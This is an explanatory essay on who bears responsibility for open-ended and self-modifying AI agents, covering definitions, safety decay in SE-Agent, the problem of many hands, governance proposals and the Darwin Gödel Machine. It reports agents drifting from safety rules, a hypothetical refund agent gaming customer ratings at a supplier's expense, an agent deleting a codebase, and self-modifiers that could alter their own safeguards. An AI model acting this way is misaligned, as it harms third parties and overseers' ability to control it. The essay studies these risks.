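# Who is responsible for making open-ended AI safe: developers, researchers, regulators and users

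## What open-ended AI is and why responsibility for it is hard to divide

Open-ended AI is AI that keeps producing things its observers find new and can learn from. Researchers call these things artifacts, which can be programs, designs, board game strategies or habits of behaviour. The idea comes from artificial life, a field whose researchers wanted to reproduce the endless inventiveness of biological evolution on computers, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) recounts. Much current work builds on large language models and concerns agents, which are AI models that are given tools and a task and act over many steps with little human direction. A self-modifying agent can also change its own code, instructions, memory or tools.

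A toaster's maker decides what it will do, checks that it does it, and is responsible if it causes a fire. With an open-ended AI system, the maker decides how the system will search but learns what it finds only after it runs. By then, other people may be running the system and giving it their own data. If one of its artifacts hurts somebody, it is far from obvious who should have foreseen the harm.

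### Novelty and learnability

Eight researchers at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a definition with two conditions. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if its artifacts, taken in order, are novel and learnable to some observer. Write $X_T$ for artifact number $T$. An observer who has watched the first $t$ artifacts has a statistical model for predicting the ones still to come, and $\ell(t,T)$ is the loss, the size of the error, when the observer uses that model to predict $X_T$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over whatever chance there is in the system's output, $\forall$ means "for every" and $\exists$ means "there is". Novelty is the condition

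$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Freeze the observer's knowledge at any step $t$ and pick any later artifact $T$. Somewhere beyond it comes an artifact $T'$ that the observer predicts even worse. Learnability is the condition

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t'\ \text{with}\ t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

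An observer who has followed the system up to $t'$ predicts the same artifact, $X_T$, better than one who stopped at $t$.

Suppose a system writes one program after another, and take some invented losses:

| Observer has watched up to step | Loss on artifact 20 | Loss on artifact 30 | Loss on artifact 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| 20 | – | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 30 | – | – | 2.3 |

If an observer stops learning at step 10, their prediction errors climb from 2.0 to 4.5, as the top row of the table shows. If they keep watching, the error on artifact 40 falls from 4.5 to 2.3, as shown in the last column. A single late artifact may be easy to predict, as long as a harder one always follows. The two conditions also allow an observer to keep learning without getting any better at predicting what comes next. In the table, an observer who updates every ten steps has errors of 2.0, 2.2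 and 2.3.

Hughes and colleagues use a television to show why they require both novelty and learnability. If the set shows random noise, a viewer soon learns the noise's pattern, and the output isn't novel because nothing gets harder to predict after that. If somebody keeps switching to arbitrary new channels, the surprises return, but the output isn't learnable because the old channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

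Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse finds the designs new but can't learn from them, a student of aerospace engineering finds them new and learns from them, and an alien who knows far more about the subject finds nothing new. The observer also chooses, through the loss, which features of an artifact count, and must do so before knowing anything about the system. This requirement looks like the definition's greatest weakness for safety purposes. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of open-endedness in communities of language-model agents, raises the problem that most definitions need the dimensions of analysis in advance, while open-ended systems produce novelty along dimensions nobody can fully anticipate. For example, an engineer who tracks how fast a system's programs run may get better at predicting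 their speed every week and miss that they have started copying customer records.

Even long observation of a system can miss some of its behavior. Hughes and colleagues count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended to human experts because, during training, it kept finding new strategies that beat people who had studied its earlier ones. Yet other researchers later found strategies, simple enough for amateurs to learn, that beat reimplementations of its successor AlphaZero.

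Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, have a different complaint: an agent can go on producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They define open-endedness by useful information instead. Their "bit-equivalent" of a level of reward $\rho$ is

$$B_\rho=\inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ge\rho}\mathbb{I}(\theta;A)$$

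where $\theta$ is what the agent does not yet know about its environment, $A$ is the action it picks, $\bar r_\theta(A)$ is the average reward for that action and $\mathbb{I}$ measures how much information about $\theta$ the choice of action carries. In words, it is the least an agent must know to earn $\rho$ on average. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep this quantity, averaged over time, growing at least in proportion to time. Ten slot machines fail the test however long someone plays them, since knowing the best machine never takes more information than picking one out of ten.

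Zhu and Van Roy are right that novelty is not progress, and their definition is better for judging whether a system is becoming more capable. But a system can cause harm without making progress. Whether people can fairly be held responsible for an artifact depends largely on whether they could have predicted it, and Hughes and colleagues measure prediction.

### Why a safety judgment expires

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, take over the definition and add harm to it. They write $A_{t'}$ for a future artifact, $h(A_{t'})$ for the harm it does, and $M_t$ for the state of the observer's knowledge after $t$ artifacts. The estimated risk is the harm the observer expects on that knowledge:

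$$R_t(A_{t'})=\mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'})\mid M_t]$$

An artifact passes if its risk is no higher than some threshold $\epsilon$. The safety judgment fails over time when

$$R_t(A_{t'})\le\epsilon<R_t(A_{t^*})\qquad\text{for some later steps}\ t'<t^*$$

Suppose the threshold is 1 and an assessor examines the system at step 10. Artifact 20 scores 0.3 and passes, but artifact 40 scores 2.5 and fails. An approval based on artifact 20 was sound when the assessor gave it but no longer holds by artifact 40.

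The formula understates the problem. It calculates both risks from the same state of knowledge, $M_{10}$, so this assessor could have found the trouble with artifact 40 by estimating its risk at step 10. In practice, novelty means that the assessor can't predict artifact 40 well, so the estimate may be reassuring but too low. Someone who had watched up to step 30 might estimate a far higher risk. Novelty alone doesn't make later artifacts dangerous, since a system could keep producing poems that are surprising but harmless. Experiments are needed to establish whether safety really decays.

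Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured one such decay. They built SE-Agent, a coding agent that distils strategies from its past work and stores them, on the language model Qwen3-Coder-480B, and ran it through three rounds of a standard set of software-repair tasks. The agent refused 99.4% of a set of requests for harmful code before those rounds, but only 54.4% afterwards, when it could use its stored strategies. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Nobody had attacked the agent or retrained the model between the two tests. A certificate issued for the agent before the first round would therefore have been false after the third, even though one issued for the model would still have been accurate.

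That result comes from one agent on one test. Shao and colleagues also checked two models every ten steps as they trained themselves for 200 steps on tasks they had created, and found that their safety drifted down too. Even a slow decline can matter. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a hypothetical calculation in which each generation of an agent loses 1% of its compliance with safety rules. That is too little for a check on any one generation to catch, but about 40% is gone after fifty generations.

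So a single approval before release cannot settle who is responsible afterwards. It covers only the artifacts the assessor could foresee at the time. It doesn't establish who will reassess the system, how often, or who has the power to stop it if the assessment changes. Unless someone has taken on those jobs, the approval mostly records who was responsible at the start.

### From fixed models to agents that rewrite themselves

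Sheth and colleagues describe a continuum between static models and fully open-ended agents. At the static end is a language model that its developer has trained once on a fixed dataset. Hughes and colleagues judged in 2024 that such a model is not open-ended to anyone who can model that data, though it may seem open-ended to a person with an ordinary memory. Testing it before release makes sense because people will use the same model that the testers examined.

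Agents with memory come next. The underlying model stays the same while the agent around it changes, as with SE-Agent. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examines two more designs of this type, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, which change only through an external store of past experience. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, goes a little further by writing new skills as it plays, checking them and keeping them in a library for reuse. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* groups Voyager with systems that do not rewrite the mechanism by which they improve.

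The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code to improve itself, at least within programming. Each improved version then carries out the next round of improvement. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would have changed its own code only after proving that the change would help, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes. *Hyperagents* (2026) goes further, with systems that can also improve the mechanism that produces the improvements.

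This range only partly overlaps with the definition. AlphaGo was open-ended while it trained, but a finished copy that no longer learns is a fixed program. AdA, an agent that learned tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, counts as open-ended for about a month of training, after which Hughes and colleagues saw its novelty level off. In both cases, the surprises came while the developer still controlled the system. An agent with memory may produce less that is new, but it changes while someone else is using it, months after the developer last looked at it, which often makes responsibility harder to divide.

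### The parties, and what "responsible" means

Shao and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that learns that refunds earn good ratings and starts offering them to people who never asked. Imagining that agent in a furniture shop makes it easier to identify the parties involved.

- A laboratory trained the language model. It is a developer, an organisation or person that builds or trains a model or an agent.
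- A university group, the researchers, worked out and published the memory method.
- A research council paid for that work and is the funder.
- A software firm put the pieces together and sells the agent under its own name, which makes it the provider in EU law. It is a developer as well.
- The shop is the deployer, the EU's term for whoever uses an AI system under their own authority for anything other than personal purposes.
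- The employee who gives the agent its tasks each morning is the user.
- A public agency that can inspect the agent or order changes is the regulator.
- A supplier whom the shop can no longer pay, because the money went on refunds, is a third party: affected by the system, and neither its builder nor its user.

Sheth and colleagues call on much the same groups: funders, researchers, policy makers, industry and the public. But one organization can hold several of these roles. All eight people who wrote the definition above worked at Google DeepMind, which both researches and builds such systems. A company that trains a model, sells it and runs it in its own offices is developer, provider and deployer at once. The shop in the example unknowingly does part of a developer's work when it decides that customer ratings go into the agent's memory.

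The word "responsible" also has several meanings. A mechanic who fits new brakes to a van has a duty of care to test them before returning it, so that nobody is harmed. Suppose the manager tells the mechanic to skip the test because customers are waiting, and the van rolls into a parked car. The mechanic and the manager both deserve some blame, which is moral responsibility for harm that has already happened. The company that owns the garage has liability, a legal obligation to pay for the harm or put it right, even if the company's owner did nothing wrong.

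The three can apply in any combination. If the mechanic had tested the brakes properly and a hidden factory defect had caused the accident, nobody at the garage would be to blame, but somebody might still have to pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) makes the same distinction between forward-looking duties and backward-looking fault, and cautions that moral responsibility sometimes overlaps with liability. It also lists three conditions shared by most accounts of blame: the person must have had some causal influence on the outcome, been able to know what might follow, and been free to act otherwise.

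### The problem of many hands

Those conditions can be applied to the furniture shop. The laboratory trained a model that tries to please customers. The university group published a memory method that works. The software firm tested the agent on release day and found nothing wrong. The shop asked its customers for ratings, which is normal practice, and the employee saw the ratings go up and left the agent alone. They all contributed to the supplier going unpaid, but no single contribution looks like the cause.

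The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about governments, named this difficulty "the problem of many hands". In *The Problem of Many Hands*, Thompson (2004) observes that moral philosophers of the time liked to picture a lone official agonising over a terrible choice, although in modern government many officials contribute to a decision in many ways. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) rejects the two usual solutions, which are to hold whoever stands at the top responsible or to hold the group responsible as a whole. Thompson argues that both distort what responsibility means. He instead holds individuals responsible for an outcome in so far as they caused it and acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion.

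Some philosophers think Thompson overstated the problem. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that it is too hasty to conclude that responsibility cannot be assigned "in principle". Thompson himself thinks individuals can answer for more than the problem alone suggests, and in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) he recommends describing the outcome more narrowly. After an oil spill, it may be impossible to name the person who caused the environmental damage but quite possible to name the people who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. In the shop, it may likewise be impossible to say who ruined the supplier, but we can probably name who decided that the agent could grant refunds without a limit.

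Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, restates her argument that the problem arises in software at four levels. Companies make software, and often no single person in them is responsible for all the decisions. Separate groups of engineers write different parts and borrow others from outside. Programs depend on other programs. The fault may also lie in the hardware or in how it connects with the code. The person whose decision led to a failure may therefore not have worked on the part that visibly fails.

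The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, poor testing, exaggerated claims of reliability, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports among the causes. One operator had grown so used to cryptic error messages that she ignored them. The engineers who analysed the accidents found it hard to blame any one person.

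Machine learning increases the number of people involved at every level. Cooper and colleagues point out that a system may contain a ready-made model that many people built, so the problem of "many hands" also arises within that component. They also revisit another of Nissenbaum's barriers to accountability, the habit of treating bugs as unavoidable. Developers of statistical systems have more reason than earlier developers to say that some error is inherent. This excuse is even stronger for open-ended AI, because its developers intend it to produce surprising output.

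People may still be to blame for harm from an open-ended system even if they could not predict the particular output that caused it. Some philosophers describe a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly answer for a harm because nobody could foresee or control the machine. Thompson, however, holds that an executive can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen it, if mistakes of that type are common and a competent person would guard against them. The novelty condition puts the developer of an open-ended system in a similar position. At step 10 nobody can say what artifact 40 will be, but everyone who knows the system is open-ended knows that it will produce artifacts they cannot predict. The learnability condition weakens the excuse further, since anyone who had kept watching would have predicted artifact 40 better. "We could not have known" is therefore a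 weak defence for a party whose job was to keep watching, but a fairly good one for a party who had no such job and no access.

A great deal therefore depends on assigning responsibility beforehand. In 2014, Thompson proposed appointing named overseers to monitor how an organisation works and change it where necessary, so that if they fail "we will know whom to blame". He admits the irony that this creates more hands. His remedy also requires an overseer who can see enough. In the furniture shop example, the shop holds the memory, the software firm holds the code and the laboratory holds the model, and none of them can monitor all three.

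## Proposals that assign tasks to each group

In the furniture shop example, nobody could watch the whole agent, and nobody had told anyone to try. Several groups of researchers have proposed ways to assign such jobs before anything goes wrong. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) contains one such proposal, a list written specifically for open-ended AI. Five researchers, four of them at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, first presented the list at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR.

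ICML, another large machine-learning conference, accepted a revised version, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, for July 2026. In the abstract, the same researchers turn their earlier plea into a condition, writing that people must deal with the dangers before large-scale deployment and that existing safety frameworks alone probably won't be enough. *What If AI Never Stops Learning?*, a 2026 announcement by the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, where one of them now works, takes a softer position, with safety research advancing alongside capabilities. If safety must come first, somebody has to decide whether the dangers have been dealt with, and the list doesn't assign that decision to anyone.

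### Seven risks and six requests

Sheth and colleagues sort the dangers under seven headings:

1. **Unpredictability.** When an agent learns by trial and error to earn a reward, its designer can study the reward and guess what the agent will do. Open-ended search often has no fixed objective to study.
2. **Creativity against control.** The freedom that lets a system find things nobody asked for also makes it hard to steer, and instructions go out of date as it gains skills.
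3. **Misalignment.** The system may pursue goals its designers did not want. Its goals can drift, and several agents that each mean no harm can push one another into doing some.
4. **Poor traceability.** Researchers often can't recreate the conditions a system passed through. If they change one starting condition to see what difference it makes, the effect gets tangled up with everything random that happened afterwards.
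5. **Resource costs.** Long searches use a great deal of computing and human checking, with no guarantee of a useful result.
6. **Trade-offs** between speed, novelty and safety.
7. **Social and human risks.** These include more novelty than society can absorb, a gradual shift in people's values, energy use and uncertainty about who is accountable.

The requests are shorter, and their wording varies in strength:

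- Funders "could" urge open-endedness researchers to address the risks of their work, and could pay for safety mechanisms and evaluations.
- Open-endedness researchers should make safety a critical part of their field.
- Safety researchers should study the risks peculiar to open-ended AI. They could also put it to use, for example to search for weaknesses in ordinary models.
- Policy makers should make audits compulsory for "sufficiently capable" open-ended AI, under rules that allow for systems that change.
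- Companies that deploy such systems "must" build oversight mechanisms and guardrails and test them rigorously. They should also evaluate societal and catastrophic risks together with outside parties, academics and governments.
- Somebody should educate the public and consult it about priorities. Sheth and colleagues don't say who.

The workshop version does not pair requests with risks. The closest matches seem to be these:

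| Risk | Closest request | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability | Compulsory audits; tested guardrails | How often to repeat the audit |
| Creativity against control | Oversight by the deploying company | Who sets the limits and who may loosen them |
| Misalignment | Research, and money for it | Who decides that the research has got far enough |
| Poor traceability | None directly, though an auditor would need records | Who must keep the records |
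| Resource costs | Consulting the public | Who has to act on the answer |
| Trade-offs | The company's joint risk evaluation | Who chooses for a given use |
| Social and human risks | The same evaluation; consulting the public | Who pays for harm |

Research gets the clearest mandate, with three of the six requests addressed to researchers or their funders. That is natural in a paper written for a research conference, but it makes the list strongest on what people should find out and weakest on what they should do when something goes wrong.

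### Tasks without an owner

Suppose the shop's agent starts refunding everybody on a Saturday night. Sheth and colleagues want a human in the loop who watches new artifacts and can intervene or keep a bad one from feeding into later ones. A table in the 2026 version lists rolling back or retraining as the response to failure for ordinary AI, and stepping in early and aborting the run for open-ended AI. Stopping therefore matters more than it does for a fixed model. But the paper asks industry only to build and test the mechanism. It doesn't specify who may stop the agent, whether the software firm may do so against the shop's wishes, or who bears the loss after a false alarm. An employee who will have to answer for a needless shutdown, but not for a late one, will probably let the refunds continue until Monday.

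Nobody on the list has to pay for harm, either. In their discussion of social risks, Sheth and colleagues write that it is unclear whether developers can be blamed for what such a system does, and that assigning responsibility will take new frameworks. They don't ask anyone to write one. They assign policy makers audits, which may prevent some harm but don't help a supplier who has already gone unpaid.

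The proposal gives users no task. It includes them only as members of the public, who should be consulted because a few companies hold the resources to run open-ended AI. That premise was reasonable for expensive searches in early 2025, but it has dated quickly. The 2026 version itself cites OpenClaw, an agent that people run for themselves. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, write that users can now easily get agents that control a whole computer, often with broad access to private files or email. Granting that access is a safety decision, so a list of duties ought to include one for users, even if it is only to limit what the agent can reach.

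The technical proposals also leave decisions unassigned. Sheth and colleagues suggest confining exploration to an "$\epsilon$-ball", so that the system tries only things within a set distance of what is already known. They also suggest a complexity budget, so that artifacts don't become too complicated for people to evaluate, and layered oversight, in which a monitor that uses few resources checks every artifact and passes the worrying ones to a monitor that uses more. Somebody has to choose the distance, the budget and the threshold for passing an artifact on. If the firm that sells the agent chooses all three, it will be under commercial pressure to loosen them.

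### When is a system "sufficiently capable"?

The compulsory audit is the most concrete request, but it depends on a phrase that Sheth and colleagues don't define. Companies building advanced AI already use something similar called a capability threshold, which is a level of performance that triggers extra safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a report led from the University of Oxford, explains that capability is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on who is using the system and in what setting. Aviation, by contrast, has a limit for the harm itself. In the United States, the regulator, rather than the manufacturers, sets that limit at one per billion flight hours for failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely.

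Capability thresholds suit open-ended AI even less, because an agent may cross a threshold after it has been audited. It may also become more dangerous for reasons that have little to do with capability, as SE-Agent did once it could use its stored strategies.

Ziosi and colleagues note that developers increasingly measure "marginal risk", the extra risk over some baseline, and that the baseline may be the company's own previous model. They warn that total risk can then climb unnoticed because each step looks small. If an agent rewrites itself every night, its previous version is only a day old, so an auditor would do better to keep comparing it with the version that people originally approved.

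A more workable trigger might be what the agent has permission to do. One test would be whether it can change its own code, memory or tools. Another would be whether it can spend money or act on the data of people who never agreed to deal with it. The refund agent meets both tests, although it is not remarkably capable. Many other modest systems would also qualify, so lawmakers would need a light check for most of them and a full audit for a few. They would still have to draw a line somewhere, but an inspector could see which side of it a system was on.

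Lawmakers would also have to decide who hires the auditor. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires outside assessors under certain conditions. But Ziosi and colleagues point to studies of early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes veto the publication of bad results. A law that only requires developers to get an audit could result in the same arrangement.

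### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues draw the sixth risk as an "impossible triangle" of speed (how fast a system produces artifacts), novelty (how original each one is) and safety (how well the system keeps to predefined constraints). According to the diagram's caption, a system cannot satisfy all three at once, so someone must limit one of them. In their examples, drug discovery should give up speed and some novelty for safety, while games and art can give up some safety because less is at stake. A self-driving car needs quick and reliable responses but not much novelty.

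These are sensible illustrations, but they don't prove that the triangle is impossible. Sheth and colleagues offer no theorem, and no experiment that holds two of the quantities fixed and watches the third. Their text is also more cautious than the caption, saying that improving two "often compromises the third". They are inconsistent about safety too. Earlier in the paper, they define it as the ability to identify, assess and reduce risks, and reject definitions that depend on spotting errors because nobody can list in advance the errors of a system that produces new things. But the triangle relies on constraints that somebody fixed beforehand.

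It is easy to defend the weaker claim that limited review capacity forces a firm to trade off speed, novelty and oversight. Suppose a firm's three reviewers have 120 hours a week between them. If each artifact takes two hours to check, they can check 60. If the artifacts become stranger and take six hours each, they can check only 20. The firm must then slow the system down, make its output less novel or let 40 artifacts a week through unchecked. Nine reviewers could check all 60, and so could three with much better tools.

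This weaker version is more useful for assigning responsibility. If the triangle were a law of nature, a company could present an unsafe release as an unavoidable result of innovation. In the example, a particular manager decided to keep the system running at full speed with three reviewers, and can be asked to explain that decision.

### Three objections

Sheth and colleagues discuss three objections to their position. The workshop version covers these objections in a single paragraph without replying to each one, though the rest of the paper provides most of an answer.

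Some people fear that too much caution will stifle the field, because safety mechanisms will leave systems unable to innovate. Sheth and colleagues concede that safety work might slow progress, but they argue that a rule removes only part of the space a system can search and leaves it free to explore the rest. This seems right for a rule such as "never touch customer records". It is less convincing for a tight limit on novelty, which could stop a system from being open-ended at all. They don't measure how much either kind of rule reduces innovation. The objection does hold where little can go wrong, as in designing levels for a game, and Sheth and colleagues come close to admitting this when they discuss games and art.

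Another view is that today's systems are too weak to do great harm, so safety work can wait. Sheth and colleagues reply that designers should build safety in from the start and avoid risks before they arise. Casper and colleagues call the underlying difficulty an "evidence dilemma", in which early precautions may prove unnecessary or useless, but waiting for clear evidence can mean neglecting a risk altogether. By 2026 the case for waiting had become much weaker. Casper and colleagues report that in July 2025 an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase. An agent doesn't need to be open-ended to do this kind of harm, which depends on what the agent can access, and open-ended agents can access the same things. The objection still has some force for experiments that run on an isolated machine and cannot affect anyone else's property.

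The third objection is that open-ended systems are uncontrollable by nature, so safety mechanisms are futile. Sheth and colleagues can't easily reject the premise, because they themselves write of the systems' "inherent unpredictability and uncontrollability". They can reply, as they do about fixed rules, that imperfect measures still prevent some failures. A stronger reply is that people don't need to predict a system to switch it off or keep it away from a bank account. If a system really were beyond all control, that would be a reason not to deploy it and would hardly excuse anyone who did.

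### Leaving most of the work to designers

Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman raised the tension between creativity and control in 2020, before the list appeared, in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. Sheth and colleagues cite them for that tension and for the need to think differently about alignment when there is no explicit reward to correct. A designer of open-ended AI mostly gives incentives indirectly, by structuring the search so that it is likely to produce valuable artifacts. On this view, whoever structures the search makes the important safety decisions, before there is any product for a regulator to inspect. Clune has since helped to build the Darwin Gödel Machine, an example of the kind of AI the paper warned about.

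Hughes and colleagues also start with the designer. The safety section of their 2024 paper covers five problems: what the AI creates and does, whether humans can understand it, whether they can guide it, how society adapts, and what goes wrong when the parts interact. They call solutions to these problems "minimum specifications" for any open-ended system worth building. By that standard, a designer who ignores them has made a defective system.

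Hughes and colleagues' best argument appeals to the designer's interest. If people can no longer understand a system's artifacts, they can't learn from them, so by the definition the system is no longer open-ended for them. This makes it useless to them as well as unsafe. Hughes and colleagues therefore want systems to alert users to unexpected and possibly important artifacts. With such a feature, the shop's agent would have reported in the first week that it had started offering refunds.

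The argument works only when the person who has to understand the system is also the person it might hurt. The shop could read the report, see that ratings were up and carry on. The supplier would still go unpaid, even though the system had met the specification. Hughes and colleagues also give governments a largely reactive role. They want decision-makers to be ready to adapt rules quickly and retrospectively as artifacts appear, and to stop harmful ones from becoming entrenched. They don't specify which decision-makers should do this or who would tell them about the artifacts.

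Ordinary safety engineering partly supports putting designers first. Ziosi and colleagues describe an international standard that ranks safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and instructions to the user last, because protection built into a product is likely to stay effective, whereas guards fail and people ignore instructions. Built-in protection is less dependable in a self-modifying agent, which may be able to alter it. Designers should still build in as much protection as they can, but someone has to check later that it is still there.

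### Naming who could solve each problem

Ziosi and colleagues take a more fine-grained approach than the list for open-ended AI. They go through the stages of risk management for the most advanced general-purpose systems, describe what nobody has yet solved, and add a line headed "Who" to each problem. Three of their problems bear closely on open-ended AI:

| Unsolved problem | Who is best placed to work on it | Type of problem |
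|---|---|---|
| Where each party's risk management begins and ends when a system is modular and other firms reuse it | Regulators, developers up and down the supply chain, supply-chain experts, standards bodies | Poor fit with established methods |
| How to use tracing tools to support accountability without sacrificing privacy or trade secrets | Developers' security teams, forensics and security researchers, regulators, standards bodies | No scientific or technical consensus |
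| How to govern systems that a developer uses only inside the company | Developers' safety and policy teams, outside evaluators, regulators | Failure to put known practice to use |

The last column may be the most useful for assigning blame because it shows where experts agree on what to do. If a company hasn't done something experts agree on, "we didn't know how" is a poor excuse, though it is a better one where there is no consensus. On this classification, a developer with no rules for its internal use of AI has a weaker excuse than one that tried to trace a failure and couldn't.

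In Ziosi and colleagues' report, "Who" means who could help solve the problem, not who must do the job in the meantime. They don't name a leader for each group, and when four kinds of organisation share a problem, each can reasonably expect another to begin. They deliberately propose no solutions, leaving those to people closer to the work. To keep the report manageable, they also don't cover monitoring and review, record keeping or communication as separate topics, though they do discuss monitoring after deployment. These continuing tasks make up a large part of the work with an open-ended system.

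The Singapore Consensus, by Casper and colleagues, has a wider base, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They included people from AI companies, government institutes and universities, and worked on the 2026 edition after a meeting in May. Its research priorities relevant to open-ended AI include monitoring agents as they run, being able to intervene, and identifying agents so that investigators can trace their actions. It also calls for ways to verify that AI systems supervising other AI are themselves trustworthy. This bears directly on a proposal by Sheth and colleagues to use a second open-ended AI as an overseer that evolves alongside the first. Without such verification, someone would have to monitor the overseer too, because it also changes.

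Casper and colleagues write that no single actor can ensure the safety of agents, and that responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platform providers and open-source communities. Including cloud providers is useful because they rent out the computers and can often cut off an agent when its owner can't be found. Ziosi and colleagues also spread the work widely, but the two documents aren't independent. Stephen Casper is a lead writer of one and an author of the other, and several other people contributed to both.

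The other proposals rely on research, but the Singapore document gives reason to doubt that research will be enough. Its contributors judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers. If they are right, many failures would still happen even with more money for open-endedness research, because the people involved already had the means to prevent such failures but too little reason to use them. The contributors do not design those incentives. They describe their document as a scientific consensus, "not a policy document", and put research on AI policy outside its scope.

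## The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents: what researchers do when they build self-improving agents

If whoever structures an open-ended search makes the first safety decisions, researchers usually make them for self-modifying agents. Three teams have described their work in enough detail to show which decisions they made. Jenny Zhang of the University of British Columbia and Jeff Clune, who co-wrote the 2020 warning about creativity and control, worked on both the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents. A group at the University of California, Santa Barbara built the third system, Group-Evolving Agents, and compared it with the Darwin Gödel Machine.

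### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with one deliberately simple coding agent. It consisted of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a short Python program that gave the model two tools: a command line and an editor that could only overwrite whole files. The model itself stayed the same throughout. What changed was the program around it, including the tools, the standing instructions and the order in which the agent did things. Each round had five steps:

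1. The system picks a parent from the archive, which holds every working agent so far.
2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one improvement that should help with coding in general.
3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code. This copy is its child.
4. The system tests the child on ten tasks from a benchmark, a standard set of programming problems. A child that can still edit code gets 50 more, and on the harder benchmark the strongest get another 140.
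5. If the child runs and can still edit code, the system stores it in the archive with its score, even if it did worse than its parent. On the harder benchmark, about half the children failed this check and the system discarded them.

The draw for parents favours good agents without always choosing the best one. If an agent solves a share $\alpha$ of its tasks and already has $n$ working children, its weight in the draw is

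$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

The left-hand fraction grows with the agent's score, and the right-hand one shrinks with every child. Suppose the archive holds an agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children, and two childless agents that solve 40% and 20%. Their weights are 0.10, 0.27 and 0.05. The 40% agent has a 65% chance of becoming the next parent, compared with 24% for the best agent and 11% for the weakest. This helped in practice, since the best agent's line of descent included two children that scored worse than their parents.

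After 80 rounds the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source Python projects, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best open-source agent that people had designed, among those the SWE-bench team had checked, scored 51.0% on the same SWE-bench tasks in April 2025. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts missing:

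| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive, so the latest agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, so the gain there was not a fluke. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

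The agents' improvements were mundane. They gave themselves an editor that could replace a single line of text, a rule to try again after a useless attempt, and a step that compared several solutions and picked one. Nobody had asked for these specific tools. But the researchers had decided what would count as an improvement and had written the rule for choosing parents and the instructions to o1, none of which the agents could change.

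### Making the improvement procedure editable

In *Hyperagents*, first posted in March 2026 and revised in November, Zhang, Clune and six others gave the agents control of part of the self-improvement process. The instructions to o1 were specific to coding, and they worked because a better coder is also better at changing its own code. Getting better at writing poems doesn't help an agent do that. A hyperagent therefore combines, in one program, a task agent that does the job and a meta agent that can rewrite both the task agent and itself. The meta agent starts with a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code.

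On Polyglot, the median score over five runs rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The team then gave the agent two tasks unlike programming. It predicted whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper, and it wrote the reward functions used to train a simulated four-legged robot to move.

| Median test score | Starting agent | Original Darwin Gödel Machine | The same, adapted by hand | Hyperagents |
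|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper decisions | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.590 | 0.710 |
| Robot rewards | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.348 | 0.372 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper decisions only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so the improvement looks larger than it was. The system's lead over the hand-adapted version is also not statistically significant. The stronger result is that the system did the adapting itself, which a person otherwise had to do.

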